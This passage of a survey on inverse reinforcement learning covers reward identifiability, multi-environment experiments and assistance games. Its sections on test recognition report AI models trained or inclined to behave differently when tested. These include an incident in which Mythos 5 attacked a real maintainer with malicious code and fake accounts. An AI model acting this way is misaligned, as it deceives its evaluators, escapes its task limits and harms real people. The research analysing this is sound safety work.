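V is the largest difference in the probability of any kind of action between the two settings. R records which setting the agent is in, with both equally likely, and I(Z; R) is the information the signal Z gives about R, calculated with natural logarithms. If the agent's guess is right 90 percent of the time, I is 0.37 and V can be at most 0.86. A clerk who acts on such guesses gives too little change to 10 percent of testers and 90 percent of customers, a difference of 0.8. If his guesses were right only 60 percent of the time, the limit would be 0.2. With perfect recognition the formula gives 1.18, which doesn't restrict V because probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

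This bound is more useful than the theorem because it gives testers a target. If no clerk could recognise testers more than 60 percent of the time, and clerks never gave testers too little change, then at most about 20 percent of ordinary customers could be getting too little. It is hard to show that no clerk could do better, because measuring how well one clerk recognises testers only shows that the signal carries at least that much information.

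### Agents built to behave differently in tests

Santos-Grueiro also simulates agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in ordinary use. A robust agent avoids the lava in both settings, while another agent takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the robust agent failed 0.009 percent of the time and the other agent 0.008 percent. In ordinary use, the robust agent failed 0.024 percent of the time and the other agent 48.4 percent.

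The other demonstration uses Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. Santos-Grueiro trained it to answer every request with one label when told in its instructions that it was being tested, and with another when told it was in ordinary use. On new requests, it always gave the intended label when the instructions were worded as in training. With paraphrased instructions, it gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 trials (15.9 percent).

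Santos-Grueiro interprets this drop as uncertainty about which of its two policies the model will follow. The counts suggest a simpler explanation, that the model had learned to react to particular words rather than to the idea of a test. It produced neither label in two thirds of the trials, and the test label in 959 of the remaining 960.

The model learned such a policy from about 1,500 training examples, which counters the objection that the policy is too complicated to learn. But those examples explicitly trained it to behave differently in tests, so the experiment doesn't show how often models do this without such training.

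### How well current models recognise tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this in models that nobody deliberately trained to behave differently in tests. Its investigation began with an accident in July 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, a hacking exercise with internet access. The model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

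To find out whether this was an isolated case, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models on them. Each exercise had a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and they searched its written reasoning for signs that it doubted the set-up:

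| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that the results of its actions were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Recognising a simulation is different from recognising a test of one's conduct. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it knows it is being tested, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent might therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet. But in the original incident Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its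 surroundings are simulated.

Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, a test of whether it would keep to its limits, in only 2 percent of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45 percent of the time. More recent Anthropic models attacked far less often, but they also recognised the test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. The newer models may only be better at recognising tests.

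The older problem of inferring a reward from behaviour applies to the models that never attacked. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, which suggests that it might attack if attacking were easier.

Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the original incident in a simulation, starting just before the attack. They edited Mythos 5's summary of its work to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As they added more, the model increasingly agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 pieces included. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples after the researchers added a section telling it not to. Testers would therefore have formed a much better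 opinion of the model by only questioning it than by watching it work.

Both ways of measuring whether a model recognises a test are limited. Asking the model afterwards doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test at the time, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes. Searching its written reasoning finds only the suspicions it writes down, so *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the result as a lower bound on how often the model suspects a test.

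To learn whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to alter that recognition while keeping the rest of the test the same. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which covert misbehaviour rose when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and fell when they inserted reasoning about being tested. Großmann cites another experiment, in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks.

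However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. How much recognition affects behaviour probably depends on the model and the test, so a high recognition rate doesn't by itself show that a good result is false.

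### Looking inside the agent

Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that the tester can observe only behaviour. Two agents that act alike in a test may differ in the computations that produce their actions, and a tester who can observe those computations may be able to tell the agents apart.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic is putting more effort into this kind of evidence. Its interpretability team used to aim to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable components. It now focuses on work that should help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' written reasoning may reveal less as the models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier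 Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The alternative is to inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Both copies score higher when the reconstruction is more accurate. When they applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They confirmed the findings with other methods, which is important because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true or readable descriptions.

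Such a tool supplies the missing signal z. It can show that a model recognised a test but not what the model would have done otherwise, which researchers can investigate by changing the activations directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations to make it behave in a test as it did with real users. Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had not been trained to show such a difference. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, suppressing the model's tendency to mention being tested made it more likely to misbehave in some scenarios.

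The same method could help explain why the newer models in AISI's exercises attacked less often. If they still attacked less often when researchers suppressed their recognition of the test, the case that they are better aligned would be stronger. It would not be conclusive, because changing activations may affect more than recognition, and a model may recognise a test in ways the researchers have not found.

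Even a perfect tool of this kind would recover only the agent's policy outside tests. Reading the reward function from the activations is harder. Suppose researchers find a quantity in both clerks' activations that rises whenever a customer gets too little change. It may represent alarm in the honest clerk and satisfaction in the dishonest one. Their behaviour in tests does not show which clerk has which response, because both keep the quantity low there by giving the correct change.

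An experimenter could make both clerks believe that no testers were present. The honest clerk would still keep the quantity low, while the dishonest clerk would raise it at every opportunity. Calling the quantity the dishonest clerk's reward assumes that he pursues what he wants. Like the man who eats chocolate every evening, he might instead be acting from compulsion, or he might want the quantity low and systematically act against that want.

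A language model also has no part labelled "reward". Developers compute rewards outside the network during training and use them to adjust it. Training leaves a large set of numbers that influence behaviour, and someone has to decide which of them represent goals and which represent beliefs, habits or errors. One possible rule is that a goal is anything that consistently guides the model's choices across many situations. That is a normative assumption, and if applied to people, it would classify their most stubborn bad habits as things they want.

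## More environments and repeated corrections

The woman who always goes to the study doesn't reveal whether she prefers the kitchen or the garden, but an observer could find out by locking the study. Amin and Singh (2016) apply this idea in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner observes the same demonstrator in several environments that have the same states but different transitions, and keeps only the reward functions that fit her behaviour in all of them. They assume that she is exactly optimal, that the learner sees her whole policy in each environment, and that rewards depend only on the state.

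### Ambiguity that experiments can and cannot remove

Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every possible environment. They prove that this happens exactly when one function equals a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four rooms are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this harmless ambiguity representational unidentifiability, and no experiment can remove it.

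Experimental unidentifiability is ambiguity between reward functions that fit the environments tried so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment. The question of the kitchen and the garden is an example, and a suitable experiment resolves it.

The zero reward is also consistent with whatever the demonstrator does in every experiment. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to find the right reward function only if the demonstrator cares about something. If she is indifferent to everything, a wrong answer does her no harm. A method guaranteed to detect indifference would fail for other people, because an indifferent person might act exactly like someone who loves the study.

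Potential shaping does not appear here because its extra term depends on the next state, while these rewards depend only on the current one. If the learner also allowed rewards to depend on the next state, adding environments with the same discount factor would never rule out shaping.

### Choosing the environments

A learner that can create any environment needs only a few. Suppose the woman's house has 100 rooms. The learner pairs the rooms and lets her either stay in each room or move to the other one in its pair. The room she settles in is worth at least as much as the other. One experiment tests all 50 pairs and leaves 50 candidates for the best room, and after seven experiments only one candidate remains. A similar process finds the worst room. The learner then assigns 1 to the best room and 0 to the worst.

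It then offers her a choice in each of the other rooms. She can stay there forever, or enter a lottery that sends her to the best room forever with probability p and to the worst room forever otherwise. Suppose the garden is worth 0.3. At p = 0.5 she takes the lottery, so the garden is worth at most 0.5. At p = 0.25 she stays, so it is worth at least 0.25. Each answer halves the remaining interval, and the learner can search for the values of all the rooms at once. After six rounds, the middle of each interval is within 0.01 of the true value.

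The procedure takes about 20 experiments. In general, for d states and a permitted error of ε, the number of experiments grows only in proportion to log(d/ε). However, the procedure requires a house whose doors lead to random rooms and then lock forever. Nobody can build one, and Amin and Singh call this degree of control unrealistic.

They therefore also study a learner that has to choose from a fixed list of environments. For each environment, the learner works out the smallest volume of reward functions it could exclude, whatever behaviour it observes, and it picks the environment where this minimum is largest. If the best strategy can guarantee to exclude a certain volume with n experiments, this greedy rule comes within ε of that volume after n·ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the total volume. With V = 1 and ε = 0.01, the greedy rule needs about 23 experiments to come that close to the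 best strategy's result with five. But this guarantee only compares the greedy rule with other strategies that use the same list. If no environment on the list makes the woman choose between the kitchen and the garden, no strategy can learn which she prefers.

Amin and Singh tested the greedy rule in simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The learner could only add or remove walls. They measured the largest error in the reward of any square. With a single maze, the best of many attempts had an error above 5. After 25 mazes, the greedy rule reduced the error to 0.27, while the better of two random methods reduced it to 0.97. The greedy rule had reached that level after 16 mazes.

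Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by regret instead of volume. Their learner looks for the environment in which its best policy, given its current beliefs, would lose the most on average. This avoids experiments on rewards that would never affect behaviour. One of their mazes has three goals, and the expert walks to the nearest. An observer who never changes the maze sees only that goal, however long they watch. Their learner found all three goals in three rounds by moving obstacles. Random mazes were much less useful, and in some the expert could not reach any goal.

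They also tried harder simulated tasks in which every method saw 50 expert demonstrations. In the results below, 100 is the expert's level and 0 is that of a random policy, both in environments where nobody had watched the expert:

| Task | Reward learned in one environment | Environments chosen at random | Environments chosen by regret | Copying the expert's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 52 | 53 | 71 | 22 |
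| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 34 | 56 | 52 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 16 | 40 | 35 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 | 130 |

Using varied environments made a clear difference for the hopper and the running robot, but selecting them carefully did not. Careful selection helped in the maze and probably for the swimmer. Inferring a reward is not always worthwhile. The swimmer's movements, for example, worked so well in the altered environments that copying them was best.

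Other kinds of feedback need variety as well as demonstrations do. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) also consider comparisons between two trajectories, corrections and emergency stops. They prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves the reward ambiguous if another environment offers trade-offs that the first lacks. For example, if every route through a park crosses the same length of gravel, no comparison of routes can show how much a walker dislikes gravel.

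Their method chooses environments first and then the feedback to give in each. In a simulated grid, it led to zero regret in unseen layouts after demonstrations in about four environments on average, whereas spreading the same number of demonstrations at random left substantial regret. But a teacher who already knows the true reward function chooses the environments. The result shows how few environments can be enough, but it doesn't show how a learner without that knowledge could find them.

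### Two environments for a noisy demonstrator

Cao and colleagues show that when the demonstrator is noisily rational, two environments are typically enough. In a single environment, their formula for the reward leaves one free number per state, the value v(s). If the demonstrator has the same reward function in two environments, both formulas must give the same result:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

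The subscripts stand for the two environments, which may differ in their transitions, their discount factors or both. Each pair of state and action gives one equation, so 100 states and 4 actions give 400 equations for only 200 unknown values.

These equations can never determine a constant added to all rewards, because it raises every value in an environment by the same amount. If they determine everything else, Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing. Formally, the equation

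w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s′)] for all states and actions

must have no solutions other than constant functions. The learner can then recover the reward function up to a constant. It also recovers the scale, which Amin and Singh's learner could not, because the amount of noise provides a unit of measurement. This requires knowing λ.

The noisy person in rooms A and B provides a small example. With λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this person stays in A 75 percent of the time and chooses evenly between the actions in B. Let D be the difference in value between the rooms, v(A) − v(B). The formula gives

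R(A, go) − R(A, stay) = ln(0.25/0.75) + 0.9·D = −1.10 + 0.9·D.

This environment does not determine D. If D is 0, the person dislikes pressing "go". If D is 1.22, they don't mind pressing it but would rather be in A than in B.

Now suppose the door in A jams, so that both actions leave the person in A. The future is then the same either way, and only the immediate rewards affect the choice. If the person now picks each action half of the time, R(A, go) must equal R(A, stay), so D = 1.10/0.9 = 1.22. Setting the reward for staying in A to 0 gives all the others:

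| Room | Stay | Go |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.53 | −1.63 |

In B, "go" costs 1.10 more than "stay". This exactly offsets the better prospects in A and explains why the person chooses evenly there.

The four equations contain three unknown differences, so one equation is left over as a test. With the door in A jammed, these rewards imply that a person who starts in B presses "go" 64 percent of the time. If the real frequency is different, no reward function fits both records, and one of the learner's assumptions is wrong.

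The second environment has to differ enough from the first. If the door sticks only once in a hundred tries, the equations still have a single solution, but the person's behaviour hardly changes. An error in the measured log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two choice frequencies) then affects D about a hundred times as much as with a jammed door, so the learner would need roughly 10,000 times as many observations to compensate. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that, in practice, the solution's sensitivity to small errors matters as well as its uniqueness.

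The calculation also assumes that pressing "go" in A has the same reward whether or not the door opens. If the person dislikes the walk from A to B, they avoid "go" while the door works and stop avoiding it when the door jams. The learner would wrongly conclude that the person dislikes B.

### How to check whether two environments are enough

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn Cao and colleagues' condition into a test a computer can run. They write the equations as a matrix with one column for each unknown value and calculate its rank, the number of independent equations. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. For rooms A and B with the jammed door, the rank is 3, as required.

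If only the discount factor differs, the test is simpler. The learner subtracts each action's transition matrix from that of a fixed reference action and stacks the differences into one matrix. This matrix must have rank n − 1, which means the actions must differ enough in where they lead. Rooms A and B pass this test too, so watching a patient and an impatient person with the same rewards would also determine D.

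In simulations with 18 states, 5 actions and random transitions, the rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials. The test also succeeded on a 100-square grid where moves went in a random direction 40 percent of the time in one environment and 20 percent in the other. Because estimated transition probabilities are never exact and even tiny errors can change a rank, Rolland and colleagues also calculate how large a safety margin the test needs.

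Rolland and colleagues prove that in some environments a learner cannot identify the reward, however many experts it watches. The cause is an exogenous variable, one that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather. Suppose we add 5 to the woman's reward in every room whenever the sun shines. All her policies gain the same amount, so her choices stay the same in every house and climate. This ambiguity is harmless as long as nobody can influence the weather she gets, but a learner that later books her holidays would need to know how much she likes sunshine.

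They therefore also give a test for a weaker goal, acting optimally in one particular new environment. The test checks whether watching an expert there would further reduce the ambiguity about the reward. If not, every reward function that fits the earlier observations leads to optimal behaviour in the new environment. In a simulated grid with changing wind, the reward remained unidentifiable, but after observing four experts under different wind patterns, the learner could act optimally under new ones.

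Restricting the form of the reward can also help. In a model of a firm that invests under random changes in productivity, the matrix had a rank of 552 instead of the required 799. The reward became exactly identifiable when Rolland and colleagues assumed it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: output, existing capital and new investment.

All of these results assume that the demonstrators have the same reward function and the same known noise. This is a strong assumption about two different people, since a patient person and an impatient one may also like different things. The equations would then combine two sets of tastes. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person while the environment changes, which is more plausible in economics, where taxes and prices change often. The learner then has to assume that the person's tastes stay the same meanwhile.

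### Learning from surprises

Amin and colleagues introduced repeated inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner acts on a human's behalf in a series of tasks. The human's reward in each task is the sum of a task reward R, which the learner knows, and a part θ, which it doesn't know and which stays the same across tasks. When parking a car, for instance, R rewards getting into the space, while θ covers things like not boxing in the neighbours. The human cannot write θ down but can demonstrate the best behaviour in any task.

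If the learner chooses the tasks, it can identify θ by adding a bonus or penalty to each room's reward. It sets the kitchen's reward to 0 as a reference, and in every other room the woman can either stay forever or go to the kitchen forever. If she stays in the garden despite a penalty of 0.5, the garden's own reward must be at least 0.5. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine the reward of every room to within 0.01, however large the house is. Unlike the lottery method, this one also recovers the scale of the rewards, because the bonuses and penalties are in known units.

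Tasks usually come from elsewhere, and Amin and colleagues therefore let nature choose them, even in the way that is worst for the learner. Each round has four steps:

1. Nature presents an environment and a task reward.
2. The learner proposes a policy.
3. The human compares its value with that of the best policy and accepts it if the loss is at most ε.
4. If the loss is larger, this counts as a surprise, and the human demonstrates the best policy.

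The goal is to limit the total number of surprises, not to identify θ.

Their algorithm keeps a region containing every value of θ still under consideration. Suppose only the rewards of the study and the garden are unknown, each between −1 and 1. The possible pairs form a square. The learner draws a circle around the square and assumes both rewards are 0, the values at the centre. If a task adds a small bonus for the garden, the learner proposes the garden. If the woman is surprised and goes to the study instead, she must value the study more than the garden. The learner discards the half of the circle where the garden has the higher reward, draws the smallest ellipse around the other half, and uses its centre in the next task.

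Every surprise removes part of the region. With d unknown rewards, its volume shrinks at least by a factor of e^(−1/(2(d+1))), which is about 15 percent for two unknowns and half a percent for 100. But the region can't shrink to nothing. A surprise requires a loss of more than ε, so a cut never removes values that are within ε/2 of the true reward in every state. The number of surprises is therefore at most

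2d(d + 1)·ln(4√d/ε).

With values scaled to an average per step and ε = 0.1, this gives:

| Unknown rewards | Maximum number of surprises |
|---|---|
| 2 | 48 |
| 10 | about 1,060 |
| 100 | about 121,000 |

The limit for 100 unknown rewards would be too high to reassure a real user much. It is lower if the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, because d is then the number of features.

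Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm faces a number of surprises at least proportional to d·log(1/ε). In the proof, an adversary tests each unknown reward in turn, setting the task reward so that the two possible answers are equally likely. The learner is wrong about half of the time, and each answer only halves the uncertainty about one reward. With 100 unknowns, it can expect about 50 surprises in each pass through the list. This lower bound is smaller than the algorithm's guarantee by roughly a factor of d.

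A different kind of bound applies when the set of possible reward functions is finite. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) describes a result by Joshi and colleagues for rewards that mark each answer as right or wrong. The learner sees a correct answer in every round but is never told whether its own answer was also correct. It still makes at most log₂ N mistakes, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. With a million candidates, it makes fewer than 20 mistakes.

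These bounds limit how many mistakes the learner makes, but not when it makes them. In the work of Amin and colleagues, a mistake may come after a million tasks without one, as soon as a new kind of task appears. The learner can be sure it knows θ to within ε only when no possible task could cause another mistake, and a learner that does not choose its tasks can't bring this about.

The guarantee also depends on the human noticing every loss above ε. Amin and colleagues say that a loss the human does not notice arguably should not count as a mistake. This seems reasonable for a badly parked car, but less so for a financial adviser's poor investment that the client won't notice for twenty years.

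People usually see a learner's actions rather than its whole policy, so Amin and colleagues study a version in which the human objects to any action that is worse than the best one by more than ε. The human then takes over from that point, because restarting might never lead back to the situation in which the learner went wrong. A single demonstration may be unrepresentative, so the learner collects a batch of corrections before it changes its estimate. The bound grows by a factor of about 1/ε², which is 100 for ε = 0.1.

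### A learner that changes the human's situation

A learner that works alongside a human changes the human's environment by acting. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) studies a case in which both have the same reward function but only the human knows it. At the start of each episode, the learner commits to a policy and the human responds to it. For example, if the learner unlocks doors in a maze, its policy determines which routes the human can take. The learner can therefore experiment with different environments during the task itself, but each policy it tries is also its attempt to help the human in that episode.

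If the learner's policy can produce arbitrary transitions and the human responds optimally, one episode can be enough to identify the reward function. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that for every reward function that depends only on the state, there is an environment in which the optimal response identifies it up to scale and a constant. Finding this environment generally requires already knowing the reward function. But a learner can guess the reward function, create the environment that would confirm the guess, and see whether the human responds as predicted.

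The practical algorithm doesn't need such power. In each episode, the learner picks a random reward function that fits all earlier responses, commits to its part of the best joint plan for that function, and uses the human's response to rule out more functions. Regret per episode eventually falls to zero if every reward function that leads to a bad plan also mispredicts the human's response.

This condition can fail in ordinary situations. Suppose the woman is in the kitchen, and each evening the learner can unlock the door to either the study or the garden. She likes both better than the kitchen, so she goes through whichever door is open. If the learner always unlocks the door that is best under its current guess, it never sees her choose between the two, and it may keep opening the wrong one forever. It would learn more by changing the open door at random from moment to moment, because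 she would then wait at the door she prefers.

Kleine Büning and colleagues tested the approach in a 7-by-7 maze with three hidden rewards, where the learner could unlock two doors at a time. Its regret fell clearly over the episodes and soon dropped below that of a learner that saw only the response to its first policy. When the human was noisily rational, more observations of the same maze helped, but new mazes helped much more. A noisy human also makes planning harder because the best policy to commit to may depend on where the episode starts. Standard methods that build one plan for all starting points therefore no longer work.

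### The assumed planner

All these methods assume that the learner knows how the human turns rewards into actions, though it may not know how noisy the human's choices are. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that adding environments cannot replace this assumption.

Amin and Singh's lottery method would get the woman's preferences exactly backwards if she always chose the worst option. The tournaments would return her worst room as the best, and the lotteries would reverse the order of all the others. All 20 experiments would still be consistent with each other.

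A more realistic problem is that many people dislike gambling. Suppose the garden is worth 0.3 to the woman, but she refuses any lottery that gives her less than a 60 percent chance of the best room. The method then assigns the garden a value of 0.6. This is an error if her caution is a bias but not if it is part of what she wants, and offering her more lotteries wouldn't show which it is.

Comparing environments can at least show that the assumed planner is wrong, as the leftover equation for rooms A and B might. But the record doesn't determine which of the learner's assumptions to give up, and a more flexible planner will always fit the record.

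Corrections have the same weakness, since the human's objections are also behaviour. Suppose a learner shops for the man who wants to stop eating chocolate but gives in every night. When it leaves out the chocolate, he is annoyed and shows it what to buy. After enough corrections, it buys the chocolate every time and never surprises him again. The number of surprises stays within the bound of Amin and colleagues, but he still eats chocolate every night.

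## A demonstrator who knows the learner is watching: assistance games

A woman who wants a robot to make her coffee tomorrow might open a cupboard to show it where she keeps the spare filters, even though this doesn't speed up today's coffee. Standard IRL doesn't model such behaviour because it assumes that the demonstrator acts as if she were alone. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) drops this assumption and treats the human and the learner as partners in a game.

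### One reward for two players

In a cooperative IRL game, now usually called an assistance game, the human and the learner act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state, both actions and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, but both players know the learner's prior over it. At each step, both players see the state, act and see each other's action. Kosoy's delegation set-up, in which the learner can leave a decision to the human, is a special case.

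The learner helps the human get what she wants rather than adopting her wants as its own. If it infers that she wants coffee, it brings her some. Nobody has to tell the human to teach or the learner to learn, because teaching and learning both increase the reward they share.

A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair earns more on average over the possible values of θ. When both players in a cooperative game have private information, general algorithms for finding such a pair take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that assistance games are easier because θ is the only private information. Their argument uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the learner an action and the human a rule of the form "if θ is this, do that". The human applies the rule, and the coordinator updates the probabilities of θ after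 seeing her action.

This turns the game into a problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state, known as a partially observable Markov decision process. The hidden state combines the ordinary state and θ, so 100 states and 10 possible values of θ give 1,000 hidden states. The coordinator needs to remember only the current state and the probabilities of θ. The problem can still be very large, because if the human has four actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible rules for choosing the human's action from θ at each step. The method also assumes that someone can instruct both players in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality.

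### Taking the longer route

The woman who always goes to the study has never shown whether she prefers the kitchen or the garden. Suppose painters will close the study tomorrow, and a robot will lay out her books in either the kitchen or the garden. The one she prefers is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 4. The robot assigns equal probability to each preference. Today she can walk straight to the study or take a longer route through the garden, which reduces her reward by 1.

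If she acts as if alone, she walks straight there and the robot has to guess. But she could take the longer route if she prefers the garden and the short one if she prefers the kitchen. If the robot expects this, the results are:

| Her preference | She always takes the short route | She uses the route as a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 7 | 10 |
| Garden | 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Average | 7 | 9.5 |

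If she prefers the garden, the detour is worth taking as long as it lowers her reward by less than 6, because without it the robot would lay out her books in the kitchen.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general point with an example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two of whichever item she values more, and the robot responds by making 90 of the same.

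Suppose θ is 0.49. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot infers that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's. Making one of each is best for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, about 0.45 to 0.55. A learner that assumes people demonstrate as they would act alone therefore gives them a reason to demonstrate differently.

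### Expert and instructive demonstrations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated grid. The human steered a robot for the first half of the steps, and then the robot started from a random square and acted by itself. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each concentrated around a known point on the map, and only the human knew the weights. The robot matched feature totals, as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does, but assumed the human was noisily rational.

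One simulated human simply collected as much reward as possible. The other chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) is the path's feature totals, φ_θ is the totals the robot would expect from someone with weights θ, and η sets how much the human cares about teaching. The first term is the reward of the path, and the second is a penalty for misleading the robot. On one map with two areas of high reward, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other. The instructive human visited both.

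The researchers tested 500 random sets of weights in each condition. Instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and to more accurate estimates of the reward function by two measures (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for all three comparisons). These statistics do not show how large the benefit was. In a second experiment, instructive demonstrations worked best when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfect behaviour cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that share an optimal path.

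No people took part. The simulated teacher had an exact model of how the robot would interpret each path, but the robot interpreted the paths without taking into account that they were meant to teach it.

### A robot that expects to be taught

A human's teaching may be useless if the robot interprets it as ordinary behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with building blocks. One block already stands on another, and the human and the robot will each add one. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

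A human acting alone who wants A has to place her block at the side. If she wants B, she can start with either position and chooses the side half of the time. If the robot's initial probability for A is b, a block at the side raises it to

2b/(1 + b).

For b = 0.2 this is only 1/3, so the robot still expects B and puts its block on top. If she puts her own block on top, the robot is certain she wants B. So she can't get shape A whatever she does. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because the formula already describes a perfect expert.

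However, a human who wants B can always start on top without losing any reward. A robot that expects her to do so can conclude from a block at the side that she wants A. The two don't have to agree on this code beforehand, because the robot can work it out by imagining a human who is dealing with a simple IRL robot that sometimes makes mistakes. If this imagined human wants B, she is slightly better off starting on top, because that leaves the simple robot certain of her goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies whenever every goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the reward.

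The advantage that creates the code can be very small. With b = 0.2, starting on top gains the imagined human 0.44 if the simple robot has a rationality of β = 1, but only 0.0025 if β = 10. At β = 10, the code emerges only if the robot assumes that she notices such small differences.

There is also a risk in expecting to be taught, because the human may not be teaching. With b = 0.2, the average rewards are:

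| | Robot assumes she acts as if alone | Robot assumes she is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| She acts as if alone | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| She teaches | 1.6 | 2 |

The figure is 1.2 because a human who wants B and isn't thinking about signals starts at the side half the time, and the robot mistakes this for a request for A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still prefer the robot that expects teaching because it lets the human get either shape. This is a good argument when someone uses the robot every day and can get to know it, but a weaker one when the robot serves strangers.

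### What signals do to the impossibility results

When several actions are equally good, a demonstrator can convey information by choosing between them, without losing any reward. Suppose the woman can reach the study by two equally short corridors. She and the learner have numbered 1,024 possible reward functions, which differ in how much she likes rooms she never visits and how much she minds walking. Over ten evenings, her left and right turns can spell out any ten-digit binary number, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of these, one for each reward function. She acts optimally every evening, yet the learner identifies a reward function that passive watching could never have revealed. The earlier theorems about rational demonstrators still hold, because they assume that her reward function alone determines her behaviour, and here her behaviour also depends on the code.

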